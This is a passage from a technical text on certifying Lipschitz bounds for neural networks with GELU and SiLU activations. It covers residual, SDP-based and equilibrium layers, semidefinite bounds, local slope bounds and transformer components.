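The first term is above 1 for every positive h, so no step size restores the guarantee. For GELU at h = 2, both terms are about 1.258. The layer reaches this factor where every pre-activation equals -√2. The one-neuron layer x - 2·GELU(x) maps -2 to about -1.909 and -1 to about -0.683, so two points 1 apart end up about 1.226 apart.

The triangle inequality would give a bound of 3.258 for the same GELU layer, so using the layer's structure still helps. But the factor of 1.258 compounds with depth. The smallest network of Meunier and colleagues has 27 convex potential layers, which would give a bound of 1.258²⁷, or about 490, with GELU. A chain of 27 one-neuron layers reaches this bound if the biases put every pre-activation at -√2 for the same input.

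Smaller steps reduce the expansion in each layer but don't remove it. In the limit of many tiny steps, the layers follow a continuous flow, and Meunier and colleagues bound how fast two points can separate under this flow. With ‖W‖ = 1, their bound implies that distances grow by at most a factor of e^(0.129t) over time t for GELU and don't grow for ReLU.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) requires the activation to be 1-Lipschitz and, as a separate condition, non-decreasing. GELU divided by 1.129 meets only the first condition. Its slopes lie in about [-0.114, 1], so the layer can still expand distances by a factor of 1.228.

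### SDP-based layers

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, generalised the convex potential layer by giving each neuron its own step size. Their layer is

$$z = x - 2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b),\qquad W^\top W\preceq T$$

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Setting every entry to ‖W‖² recovers the convex potential layer. Their SDP-based layers instead compute each entry from the sizes of the entries of WᵀW and some extra trainable scales, which avoids computing ‖W‖. The semidefinite condition WᵀW ⪯ T holds automatically, so training needs no solver.

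Araujo and colleagues prove the bound with the incremental constraint for slopes in [0, 1], and they note that the proof needs this interval. If Δv and Δs are the changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs, their argument gives

$$\|\Delta z\|^2\le\|\Delta x\|^2-4\sum_i\frac{\Delta s_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta s_i)}{T_{ii}}$$

For ReLU the sum cannot be negative. For GELU each product can be as low as -|αβ|Δv_i², and the condition on T ensures that the sum of Δv_i²/T_ii is at most ‖Δx‖². Therefore

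$$\|\Delta z\|^2\le(1+4|\alpha\beta|)\,\|\Delta x\|^2$$

Since α + β = 1, the factor 1 + 4|αβ| equals (1 - 2α)². Every SDP-based layer with GELU therefore has a valid bound of about 1.258, the same as for the convex potential layer.

Changing the output weights does not stop a GELU layer with an unscaled skip connection from expanding some distances. In the layer x + Gφ(Wᵀx + b), a neuron with input weights w and output weights g adds gwᵀ, multiplied by the neuron's slope, to the identity in the Jacobian. GELU's slope takes both signs, and if gwᵀ is nonzero, at least one sign expands some distances. A GELU layer that never expands distances therefore has to shrink the copy of the input that it passes on.

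### What the accuracy results measure

Araujo and colleagues used ReLU in all their experiments, and neither they nor Meunier and colleagues compared activations. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy a GELU network would lose by keeping the guarantee.

A small departure from the proof can noticeably change certified accuracy. The original code for SDP-based layers added 10⁻⁶ to a denominator to avoid division by zero, and the resulting layer was no longer 1-Lipschitz. Hu and co-authors found the error in 2023, and Araujo and colleagues then recomputed their results on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. For their largest network, ordinary accuracy hardly changed, from 73.3% to 73.2%. The share of test images classified correctly with a certificate against any change of length 1 fell from 27.3% to 21.5%. For changes up to 108/255, it fell from 51.3% to 47.3%, below the 49.0% of an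 earlier method that the original results had appeared to beat.

In a related experiment, Meunier and colleagues fixed the step size instead of dividing by ‖W‖². The Lipschitz constant is then unknown, so the certificate is lost. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was 85.10% with a step of 1 and 78.53% with a step of 0.01, while their certified networks scored between 75.6% and 78.5%. The experiment suggests that relaxing the constraint can raise accuracy by several points, but it provides no evidence about GELU in particular.

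### Equilibrium models

An equilibrium model has no fixed sequence of layers. Its hidden vector z is the solution of

$$z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$$

where x is the input. It acts like an infinitely deep network that uses the same weights at every layer. A feed-forward network is the special case in which W links each layer only to the next, as *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) shows. The equation then has one solution for any activation, because we can compute the layers in order. For a general W it may have no solution or several, and the model's output is then undefined or ambiguous.

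Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee a unique solution in two steps. They first require σ to be the proximal operator of a convex function f:

$$\sigma(v)=\arg\min_z\;\tfrac12(v-z)^2+f(z)$$

For ReLU, f(z) is zero for z ≥ 0 and infinite otherwise. The method also requires I - W to be strongly monotone, meaning that the eigenvalues of its symmetric part are all at least some positive number m. Training W directly often violates this condition, so the method builds W from unconstrained matrices A and B as W = (1 - m)I - AᵀA + B - Bᵀ. Repeatedly applying the layer may still fail to converge, but other iterations always converge to the solution.

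GELU can't meet the first requirement, that the activation be the proximal operator of a convex function, because it decreases on part of its domain. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, prove that the proximal operators of convex functions of one variable are exactly the functions with slopes in [0, 1]. Allowing nonconvex functions would not help, because their proximal operators also never decrease in one dimension. Later work, such as *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026), keeps the assumption.

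Revay and colleagues also weaken the condition on W. They ask for a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda\succ0$$

To prove uniqueness, suppose that the same input has two solutions that differ by Δz, so that Δv = WΔz. The slope constraint gives ΔzᵀΛ(Δv - Δz) ≥ 0, but the condition on W makes this quantity negative unless Δz = 0. They also present the solution as the minimiser of a strongly convex function, which is correct only if ΛW is symmetric. The monotone-operator argument doesn't need symmetry.

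For GELU and SiLU, the weaker slope constraint leads to a stronger condition on W:

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda-2|\alpha\beta|\,W^\top\Lambda W\succ0$$

The same argument proves uniqueness and shows that the Jacobian of v - Wφ(v) is never singular. Since the slopes are bounded, Hadamard's global inverse theorem then guarantees that a solution exists.

### The scalar case

With one neuron, the equation is z = φ(wz + c), where c contains the input and the bias. The original condition is w < 1, and for ReLU every such w gives a unique solution. The GELU condition factors into

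$$(1-\alpha w)(1-\beta w)>0$$

so the slope bounds guarantee a unique solution only for w between 1/α ≈ -7.76 and 1/β ≈ 0.886.

Outside this range, GELU has several solutions for some values of c. With w = 0.95 and c = 0.17, ReLU has only the solution z = 3.4, while GELU has three, at about 0.338, 1.403 and 3.375. Below the range, w = -10 gives the equation of the feedback loop 10/(s + 1), which has three equilibria for some constant inputs.

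The output also becomes more sensitive near the limits. For an input weight of 1 and positive w, the largest slope from input to z is β/(1 - βw). At w = 0.8, this is 5 for ReLU and about 11.7 for GELU.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extend the idea to models with memory, which solve an equilibrium equation at each time step. By construction, any two trajectories of such a model with the same input converge. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the matrix inequality behind this property contains the condition on W as one of its blocks, so well-posedness follows automatically. This fails with GELU, because a weight of 0.95 satisfies that block but the model's next state could then have three values. The models in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) similarly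 depend on a monotone activation, because inverting them requires solving an equilibrium network that relies on the theorem of Revay and colleagues.

### Replacing the activation

The shift that repaired the stability proofs can also define a new activation:

$$\psi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)-\alpha x}{\beta-\alpha}$$

Adding a suitable linear term to a non-monotone activation with bounded slopes and rescaling the result gives a function with slopes in [0, 1], which every construction in this section accepts. For GELU, this function is (GELU(x) + 0.129x)/1.258. Its slope approaches 0.102 on the far left and 0.898 on the far right, so it is more like a leaky ReLU than GELU is, and its output no longer approaches zero for very negative inputs.

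| Activation | Largest expansion by a residual layer, h = 2 | w with a guaranteed unique solution | Slopes of ψ at far left and far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | below 1 | 0 and 1 |
| SiLU | 1.200 | -10.02 to 0.909 | 0.083 and 0.917 |
| GELU | 1.258 | -7.76 to 0.886 | 0.102 and 0.898 |
| Hard-swish | 2 | -2 to 0.667 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

In a residual layer with ‖W‖ = 1 and h = 2, using ψ is the same as keeping GELU and changing the linear part:

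$$z=(I-0.205\,WW^\top)x-1.590\,W\,\mathrm{GELU}(W^\top x+b)-0.205\,Wb$$

The skip connection now shrinks the input by up to 20.5% in the directions that W acts on and leaves the other directions unchanged. Dividing the whole GELU layer by 1.258 would also restore the bound, but would shrink every direction. A ReLU layer with one neuron either passes the input through unchanged or reflects it, and neither case shrinks it. Meunier and colleagues suspect that their certificates are weaker than those of distance-preserving layers because their layers shrink some distances, and ψ would add to that shrinkage.

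### Changing the parametrisation

For an equilibrium model, we can keep GELU and change how we build W. Let V be any matrix that satisfies the original condition, built by the formula of Winston and Kolter or that of Revay and colleagues, and set

$$W=V\big((\beta-\alpha)I+\alpha V\big)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of V have real parts below 1. The GELU network with weights W then has a unique solution. In the scalar case, as V runs from minus infinity to 1, W covers exactly the interval from -7.76 to 0.886. This derivation is our own. Each training step requires a matrix inverse. Winston and Kolter need a similar inverse for their faster solver, and for convolutional networks they compute it with the fast Fourier transform.

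An equilibrium model with activation ψ and weights V avoids the inverse, and it can represent the same functions if its output layer also receives x directly. However, its solver is harder to implement, because the solvers of Winston and Kolter use a proximal operator that depends on the step size. For ReLU this operator is ReLU at every step size, but for ψ it has a closed form only at a step size of 1.

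A third way, for a feed-forward network, is to impose the LipSDP inequality with GELU's slopes during training. Revay and colleagues report that training with an earlier method of this kind, by Pauli and co-authors, took almost 50 times as long as training an unconstrained network.

Some layers can also expand distances if others contract them enough to compensate. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) combines a flow that expands distances at a rate of at most L for a time t₁ with one that contracts them at a rate μ for a time t₂. The pair is 1-Lipschitz if μt₂ ≥ Lt₁. A GELU flow with ‖W‖ = 1 has an expansion rate of at most 0.129, so a mild contraction is enough, but it has to act in every direction.

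### Using a monotone activation

The simplest remedy is to use an activation that already meets the requirements. Winston and Kolter list ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus as functions closely related to simple proximal operators. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is smooth like GELU and has slopes between 0 and 1, so it works in all the constructions unchanged.

Layers without a skip connection allow a wider choice of activations. Araujo and colleagues also give a purely linear layer that never expands distances, so any 1-Lipschitz activation can follow it, monotone or not. Examples are GELU divided by 1.129 and MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) rewrites MaxMin as a residual ReLU network and shows that LipSDP then gives a Lipschitz bound of √2, although the true constant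 is 1. The paper therefore derives new constraints for sorting activations.

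## How much looser the certificates become

Certifying a GELU or SiLU network requires a wider slope interval than [0, 1], which raises the bound. Part of the increase reflects real amplification. A single GELU neuron amplifies small changes by a factor of 1.129 when its input is near √2, so no valid bound for that neuron can be lower. The rest is conservatism, because the certificate has to cover every combination of slopes in the interval, including combinations that no input produces.

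### A network that equals x

The network f(x) = φ(x) - φ(-x) has two hidden neurons, which receive x and -x. It equals x when φ is ReLU, SiLU or GELU, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The semidefinite certificate bounds this constant by 2 for ReLU, 2.200 for SiLU and 2.258 for GELU.

These values equal 2β, which we can derive without a solver. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is √2 × β × √2 = 2β, and the best semidefinite bound is never larger than the product bound. It can't be smaller either, because the certificate must hold for all biases, and for some biases the network's slope reaches 2β. With a bias of √2 on both GELU neurons, each has a slope of 1.129 at x = 0, so the network's slope there is 2.258. With a bias of 1 on both ReLU neurons, the network's slope is 2 for all x between -1 and 1.

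When the biases are zero, the two slopes always add up to 1. The certificate does not use this relation, which loosens the bound by a factor of 2 even for ReLU. GELU's wider slope interval raises the bound by a further 12.9%, so most of the gap already exists with ReLU.

### Growth with depth

GELU's extra 12.9% compounds with depth. In a network with n hidden layers, replacing an activation that has slope interval [0, 1] with GELU, while keeping the same weights, multiplies the product bound by exactly 1.129ⁿ. It multiplies the semidefinite bound by at least 1.129ⁿ and at most (β - α)ⁿ, or about 1.258ⁿ. We calculated these two limits ourselves, assuming that the solver finds the best multipliers.

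The lower limit follows from the theorem in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that narrowing the slope interval never worsens the best bound. GELU's interval contains [0, 1.129], so its bound is at least as large as the bound for that interval. An activation with slopes in [0, 1.129] is 1.129 times one with slopes in [0, 1], so the bound for [0, 1.129] is exactly 1.129ⁿ times the bound for [0, 1].

To get the upper limit, we write each GELU slope as βt + α(1 - t), with t between 0 and 1. The change in a GELU layer's output is then β times the change for a layer with slopes t, plus α times the change for a layer with slopes 1 - t. Both sets of slopes lie in [0, 1], so the existing bound covers them. Since β and |α| sum to 1.258, the bound grows by at most this factor per layer.

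The same substitution works on the certificate itself, because swapping p and v - p leaves ReLU's constraint p(v - p) ≥ 0 unchanged. Dividing the multipliers of layer i by (β - α)²ⁱ, about 1.58ⁱ for GELU, turns any ReLU certificate into a valid GELU certificate for the same weights without a solver. The new bound is 1.258ⁿ times the original.

| Hidden layers | GELU increase over [0, 1] | SiLU increase over [0, 1] |
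|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.129 to 1.258 | 1.100 to 1.200 |
| 3 | 1.44 to 1.99 | 1.33 to 1.73 |
| 12 | 4.3 to 15.7 | 3.1 to 8.9 |
| 32 | 48 to 1,540 | 21 to 339 |

A chain of single neurons gives the lower end of these ranges, and a chain of layers of the form φ(x + b₁) - φ(x + b₂) gives the upper end. For ReLU, the slope of such a layer is a difference between two numbers in [0, 1], so its bound is 1. For GELU, one neuron can have slope 1.129 while the other has -0.129, which gives 1.258. With suitable biases, every layer reaches this value at the same input, so the network attains the larger bound.

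Even when replacing ReLU makes the semidefinite bound many times larger, it can still be well below the product bound. The product bound assumes that the direction each layer stretches most feeds directly into the direction the next layer stretches most, and the semidefinite bound can be much lower when these directions don't line up. For the random 25-layer ReLU network discussed earlier, which has 24 hidden layers of 60 neurons, the product was about 107,000 and LipSDP gave 7.9. With GELU and the same weights, the product would be about 1.96 million and the LipSDP bound between about 146 and 1,950. GELU would therefore make the LipSDP bound at least 18 times larger, but it would still be at least about a thousand times smaller than the product. On a chain of single neurons, or on φ(x) - φ(-x), the semidefinite bound is no smaller than the product.

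### Closeness to ReLU

Scaling the input can make GELU almost equal to ReLU without improving the certificate, as with the scaled SiLU earlier. The function GELU(kx)/k differs from ReLU by at most 0.170/k (0.017 for k = 10), but it has the same slope interval as GELU. In a network, this scaling amounts to multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by k and dividing its outgoing weights by k. A trained GELU network with large incoming weights may therefore behave much like a ReLU network and still need the full GELU interval.

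As k grows, the steep part of the curve gets narrower but stays just as steep. Slopes above 1.01 occur only for inputs between about 0.78/k and 3.07/k. In a deep network, the inputs to different layers may never fall in these bands at the same time, but the certificate can't account for this.

For example, in a chain of 12 neurons with weights of 1, k = 10, and a bias of -1 on every neuron after the first, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.129, but the certified bound is 4.3. The true constant is low because when a neuron is in its steep band, the neurons before it have slopes of almost exactly 1 and the neurons after it have slopes of almost exactly 0, so only the last neuron's band affects the output. With ReLU, the true constant and the certified bound are both 1, so all of the conservatism in this network comes from GELU.

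### Slope bounds over a limited range

If we know the range [a, b] of a neuron's pre-activation, we can use a narrower slope interval. GELU's slope has turning points only at ±√2, so its minimum on [a, b] is at a, b, or -√2 if the range contains it, and its maximum is at a, b, or √2 if the range contains it. The same rule holds for SiLU with ±2.399. The limits below are rounded outwards, so they are safe to use in a proof.

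| Pre-activation range | ReLU slopes | GELU slopes | SiLU slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-0.5, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0.1325, 0.8675] | [0.2600, 0.7400] |
| [-3, -1] | 0 | [-0.1290, -0.0119] | [-0.0999, 0.0724] |
| [1, 3] | 1 | [1.0119, 1.1290] | [0.9276, 1.0999] |
| [4, 6] | 1 | [1, 1.0006] | [1.0123, 1.0527] |

ReLU's slope is constant when the input range lies on one side of zero, but its slope interval is [0, 1] whenever the range contains zero, however short the range is. The smooth activations never have an exactly constant slope, but their slope intervals shrink with the range. The slope changes by at most 0.80 per unit of input for GELU and 0.50 for SiLU, so a range of width 0.1 gives an interval at most 0.08 wide for GELU and 0.05 wide for SiLU.

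This can reverse the comparison with ReLU. For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the best semidefinite bound is the largest slope the network could have under any combination of allowed neuron slopes. For φ(x) - φ(-x), whose true slope is 1 everywhere, this gives the following bounds.

| Range of x | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| all x | 2 | 2.200 | 2.258 |
| [-0.5, 0.5] | 2 | 1.480 | 1.735 |
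| [-0.1, 0.1] | 2 | 1.100 | 1.159 |
| [1, 3] | 1 | 1.172 | 1.117 |
| [4, 6] | 1 | 1.040 | 1.001 |

GELU and SiLU have tighter certificates than ReLU near zero, where shrinking the region doesn't improve the ReLU bound. Away from zero, ReLU's certificate is exact. SiLU needs larger inputs than GELU for its certificate to become nearly exact, because its slope approaches its limiting values more slowly.

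### Passing ranges through the network

Local slope bounds need a range for every neuron, which has to follow from the range of the network's input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* considers all inputs within a distance δ of a centre point and finds the ranges while it computes the certificate. At layer i, the messenger matrix M_{i-1} already limits how far the previous layer's outputs can move. It gives a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to neuron l:

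$$L_l=\sqrt{\left(W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\right)_{ll}}$$

The neuron's pre-activation then stays within δL_l of its value at the centre. The algorithm computes slope bounds over that range, chooses the layer's multipliers, forms M_i and moves to the next layer. Each range depends only on earlier layers, so the reasoning isn't circular. Computing the ranges requires only the diagonal of W_iM_{i-1}⁻¹W_iᵀ, not the whole matrix. The result depends on the biases, because they determine the neurons' values at the centre, and it holds only for pairs of inputs inside the ball.

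A chain of two GELU neurons with weights of 1 and no biases illustrates the steps. For inputs in [-0.5, 0.5], the first neuron's slope is at most 0.8675. The second neuron's pre-activation is 0 at the centre, so its magnitude is at most 0.5 × 0.8675, or about 0.434. On that range the second neuron's slope is at most 0.826, and the product of the two slope bounds gives a bound of about 0.72 for the chain. The true Lipschitz constant on this region is about 0.664, and the global certificate gives 1.274.

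The remaining looseness comes from the second range, [-0.434, 0.434]. GELU maps [-0.5, 0.5] to about [-0.154, 0.346], and using this narrower range gives the exact answer. Interval arithmetic, which passes lower and upper limits through each operation, finds such ranges with little computation but becomes loose in wide networks because it ignores dependencies between neurons. Both methods give valid ranges, so a program can compute both and keep the overlap.

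Local slope bounds can use any certified range, but not one estimated from samples. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) certifies value ranges for every neuron in networks with GELU or ReLU, so that the networks can run on encrypted data. This requires replacing each activation with a polynomial that is accurate only on a fixed range, which designers usually estimate by sampling. Kern and colleagues searched for small changes to ordinary inputs that push a neuron outside its sampled range, and they could corrupt the output for about 47% of inputs to an image classifier. Local slope bounds based on sampled ranges could fail in the same way.

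Adding GELU to *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* is simple, because the paper defines the slope bounds as the smallest and largest derivative over the input range. Its worked formulas for other activations are a poor guide, though. The tanh formula gives 0.42 as both the smallest and the largest slope on [-1, 1], although the slope at zero is 1. The formula for ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU with slopes in [0, 1] at its usual setting, gives too high a lower slope bound for negative inputs. At that setting, the formula would treat every neuron as linear, and the two solver-based versions, Acc and Fast, would return the same bound. They return different bounds for the paper's ELU networks, so the software probably uses a different formula.

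### Results on random networks

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tests no GELU or SiLU networks, so its experiments show how much local slope bounds help but not how much a negative slope loosens the certificates. The first set has 20 random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons and weight matrices with norms between 0.8 and 2.5. The input stays within distance 1 of a fixed point. The results below are for Acc, the most accurate version.

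For the 25-layer network with 60 neurons per layer, Acc gave a bound of 0.002 in 36 seconds, while LipSDP gave 7.9 in 417 seconds. But LipSDP, which uses no local information, gave a tighter bound than Acc in 11 of the 20 networks, in one case by a factor of 5.5. Acc was also slightly looser in three networks than ECLipsE, which makes the same kind of layer-by-layer choice but with global slopes.

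These losses are consistent with the theorem about narrower intervals, which assumes the best multipliers for the whole network. Choosing multipliers one layer at a time can lose the advantage of narrower intervals. Solving the full LipSDP inequality with Acc's local slope bounds would give a result at least as tight as either method, but it would take as much computation as LipSDP.

The second set has 20 larger ELU networks, with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. LipSDP was too slow to run on them whole, so the comparison uses its split version, with ten layers in each piece. For 12 networks, Acc's bound was below 0.01, while the split LipSDP bound was between 0.24 and 1,760. In the most extreme case, with 70 layers of 60 neurons, the two bounds were 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1,760. For the other eight, Acc's bound was between 55 and 37,000, and the split LipSDP bound was tighter in five.

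This split probably comes from how ranges pass through the network. A narrow range gives a narrow slope interval, which lowers the Lipschitz bound for the next layer's neurons and so narrows their ranges. Wide ranges likewise lead to wider ranges in the next layer. With GELU, a neuron with a wide range has a slope limit of 1.129 instead of 1, so ranges could grow faster in a network where they start out wide.

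### Shrinking the input region

A third experiment shrinks the region around the centre point, using leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer. The norm of the network's gradient at the centre is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so comparing an upper bound with it shows how much conservatism remains. For a five-layer network, the gradient norm was 0.235 and the product bound was 67.0. The table compares Acc with the two quicker versions, Fast and CF.

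| Radius of the region | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

At a radius of 1/625, Acc and Fast both match the gradient norm to three decimal places. In deeper networks, Acc's bound falls sharply as the radius shrinks. For 30 layers, it was about 85,000 at a radius of 1/5 and 0.009 at 1/25, where the gradient norm was 0.0015. For 60 layers, it fell from 9.3 × 10¹¹ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ between the same two radii.

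With Leaky ReLU, the bound can equal the gradient norm, because a neuron whose input range excludes zero has one known slope. If this is true of every neuron, the network is linear on the region. A GELU network is never exactly linear, so its bound would approach the gradient norm as the radius shrinks but not reach it at any positive radius. The bound would keep tightening even if some pre-activations are zero at the centre, whereas a ReLU neuron with a zero pre-activation there keeps the slope interval [0, 1] however small the radius.

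Neurons with nearly constant slopes also create a numerical problem, because the best multiplier grows as the slope interval narrows. For a single GELU neuron with inputs in [4, 6], the best multiplier is about 4,000. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* handles exactly equal slopes separately and caps the multipliers. GELU would need the cap more often, because its slopes can be nearly equal without being exactly equal.

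CF stops improving at 10.3, about 44 times the gradient norm, because it widens each interval until one end is zero. Even a neuron whose slope is known to be 1 gets the interval [0, 1]. The closed formula for GELU derived earlier would also stop improving, because it uses one interval for the whole layer, and a layer with some slopes near 0 and others near 1 needs an interval close to [0, 1]. Local slope bounds help most when each neuron keeps its own interval.

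### Results on trained networks

The last experiment used two classifiers trained on handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. One was trained with a penalty on large gradients. Both reached at least 98% accuracy. The Fast version computed local bounds around 20 inputs. At a radius of 1/2, the bounds averaged 78.7 for the ordinary network and 60.0 for the penalised one. At a radius of 1/256, they averaged 17.5 and 7.4. Attacks of size 1/2 changed 9.65% of the ordinary network's predictions and 4.25% of the penalised network's.

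A smaller region gives a smaller Lipschitz bound, but the bound applies only to inputs inside that region. The certified distance is therefore the smaller of the region's radius and the distance m/(√2·L) given earlier for a score margin m. For each input, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tries eight radii and keeps the best result. The average certified distance for the penalised network was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the distance certified using the product bound of 236.

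Local information accounts for less than half of this gain. At a radius of 1/2, all 20 inputs had the same bound of 59.96, so the position of the region made no difference. That bound alone improves the certified distance by a factor of 3.94, and shrinking the region adds a further factor of 1.56. With the same weights, GELU would raise the best semidefinite bound over all inputs by a factor of 1.44 to 1.99, which would roughly cancel the gain from the local bounds here.

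## Transformer blocks with GELU and gated SiLU units

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In GPT-2, each block first adds the output of several attention heads to every token, then adds the output of a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. Both steps normalise the tokens before using them. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) writes this out in full. GELU appears only in the feed-forward network, where the slope constraint works as before. A related constraint holds for softmax, which is used in attention. The remaining operations multiply signals together or divide them by their length, and no single slope interval covers these operations for all inputs.

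### The feed-forward part and its skip connection

Leaving normalisation aside for now, the feed-forward part computes

$$f(x) = x + W_1\,\phi(W_0x+b)$$

Let Δs be the change in the neurons' outputs. The S-procedure starts from L²‖Δx‖² - ‖Δx + W₁Δs‖² and subtracts the neurons' slope constraints, weighted by a diagonal matrix of multipliers Λ. The bound L holds if

$$\begin{bmatrix}(L^2-1)I+\alpha\beta\,W_0^\top\Lambda W_0 & -W_1-\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}W_0^\top\Lambda\\ -W_1^\top-\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Lambda W_0 & \Lambda-W_1^\top W_1\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0$$

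The skip connection adds the -1 in the top-left block and the W₁ in the off-diagonal blocks. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, the off-diagonal blocks vanish when W₁ = -½W₀ᵀΛ. The SDP-based layers of Araujo and colleagues satisfy this relation with Λ = 4T⁻¹, so they reach a bound of 1 with ReLU and 1.258 with GELU. Ordinary transformer training doesn't impose any such relation.

A simpler bound needs no solver. Writing φ(v) = v/2 + e(v), as before, moves half of W₁W₀ into the skip connection and gives

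$$L \le \left\|I+\tfrac12W_1W_0\right\| + \tfrac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|$$

The factor (β - α)/2 is the largest slope of e, which is 0.629 for GELU. This bound is never larger than the bound 1 + β‖W₁‖‖W₀‖ from the triangle inequality. The matrix inequality always gives a bound at least as tight, even with one multiplier shared by all the neurons.

With a single neuron, only the product w = W₁W₀ matters, and both the simple bound and the matrix inequality are exact over all biases.

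| w | ReLU | SiLU | GELU | GELU, triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.100 | 2.129 | 2.129 |
| -1 | 1 | 1.100 | 1.129 | 2.129 |
| -2 | 1 | 1.200 | 1.258 | 3.258 |

When the neuron reinforces the skip connection, replacing ReLU with GELU raises the bound by only 6.5%, because the skip connection contributes the same amount with either activation. When the neuron opposes the skip connection, the triangle inequality does not account for the cancellation, which loosens the bound much more than GELU's wider interval does.

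The same inequality can limit a network during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* points out that earlier methods set α = 0 to keep this training problem convex, which rules out non-monotone activations. By our calculation, GELU doesn't need that restriction. If the multipliers are fixed, a negative αβ makes the extra term convex in W₀, and adding one row and column to the matrix puts the term in linear form. A positive α makes the term concave, so leaky ReLU is harder to handle than GELU.

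### Gated units

The gated units in newer language models take the place of this feed-forward part. They multiply two linear functions of the token after passing one of them through an activation:

$$h(x)=\phi(Ax)\odot Bx$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The unit is called GEGLU when φ is GELU and SwiGLU when φ is SiLU. By the product rule, its Jacobian is

$$J(x)=\mathrm{diag}(\phi(Ax))\,B+\mathrm{diag}(Bx)\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(Ax))\,A$$

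Both terms of the gated unit's derivative grow with x. With one input and weights A = B = 1, the unit is xφ(x), and its slope is close to 2x for large positive x. At x = 10 the slope is about 20 for SiLU and GELU, and exactly 20 for ReLU. No finite slope bound β holds for all x, so the unit has no global slope interval or Lipschitz constant.

Any gated neuron with nonzero weight rows a and b also has an unbounded gradient. If b is a multiple of a, the neuron is a rescaled copy of xφ(x). Otherwise, we can hold a·x at a point where φ has a nonzero slope and let b·x grow, and the gradient grows without limit. Making the gate monotone does not prevent this. Even with a sigmoid gate, which is monotone and bounded, the gradient is unbounded whenever b is not a multiple of a.

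A bound on the input restores a finite constant. If ‖x‖ ≤ R, then |φ(t)| ≤ |t| from the sector bound and |φ'(t)| ≤ β from the slope interval, so

$$\|J(x)\|\le(1+\beta)\,R\,\|A\|\,\|B\|$$

The factor 1 + β is 2 for ReLU, 2.100 for SiLU and 2.129 for GELU. Non-monotonicity increases the bound by at most 6.5% here, while doubling the input range doubles it. The main obstacle to analyzing gated units is the elementwise product of their two branches.

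Known ranges also give a quadratic constraint for the product itself. Let p = uv, where u is the gate's output and v the other signal. For any two inputs,

$$\Delta p=\bar u\,\Delta v+\bar v\,\Delta u$$

where ū and v̄ are the averages of the two values of u and of v. Suppose u stays within r_u of a centre u_c, and v stays within r_v of v_c. Then for any t > 0,

$$(\Delta p-u_c\Delta v-v_c\Delta u)^2\le(1+t)\,r_u^2\,\Delta v^2+\left(1+\tfrac1t\right)r_v^2\,\Delta u^2$$

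A semidefinite program can use this constraint alongside the slope constraint that links Δu to the gate's input. As the ranges shrink, the right-hand side goes to zero and the constraint approaches the product's exact linearisation. This derivation is our own and, like the local slope bounds in the previous section, needs certified ranges.

### Normalisation

Normalisation supplies the bounded inputs. Layer normalisation subtracts a token's mean and divides by its typical size. If y is the centred token and d its dimension, the result before any learned rescaling is

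$$\frac{y}{\sqrt{\|y\|^2/d+\epsilon}}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The length of this vector is always below √d, which is about 27.7 for GPT-2 small, where d = 768. A SwiGLU unit that reads such tokens, with ‖A‖ = ‖B‖ = 1, therefore has a Jacobian of norm at most about 58.

Normalisation also has a large Lipschitz constant. Its slope is steepest at y = 0, where it equals 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two constants gives a bound of 18,400 for one normalised SwiGLU unit. Half of that, about 9,200, is also a valid bound, because the normalised token has a small norm where normalisation is steepest. Both bounds are far too large to be useful, and they come from tokens whose entries are almost equal. For a token whose entries have variance 1, the slope of normalisation is at most 1, so bounds on a region around real inputs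 can be reasonable even when the global bound isn't.

With ε = 0, there is no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that the official code for LipsFormer, an earlier design for Lipschitz transformers, sets ε to zero when it normalises the queries and keys in attention, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible.

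### Softmax and attention

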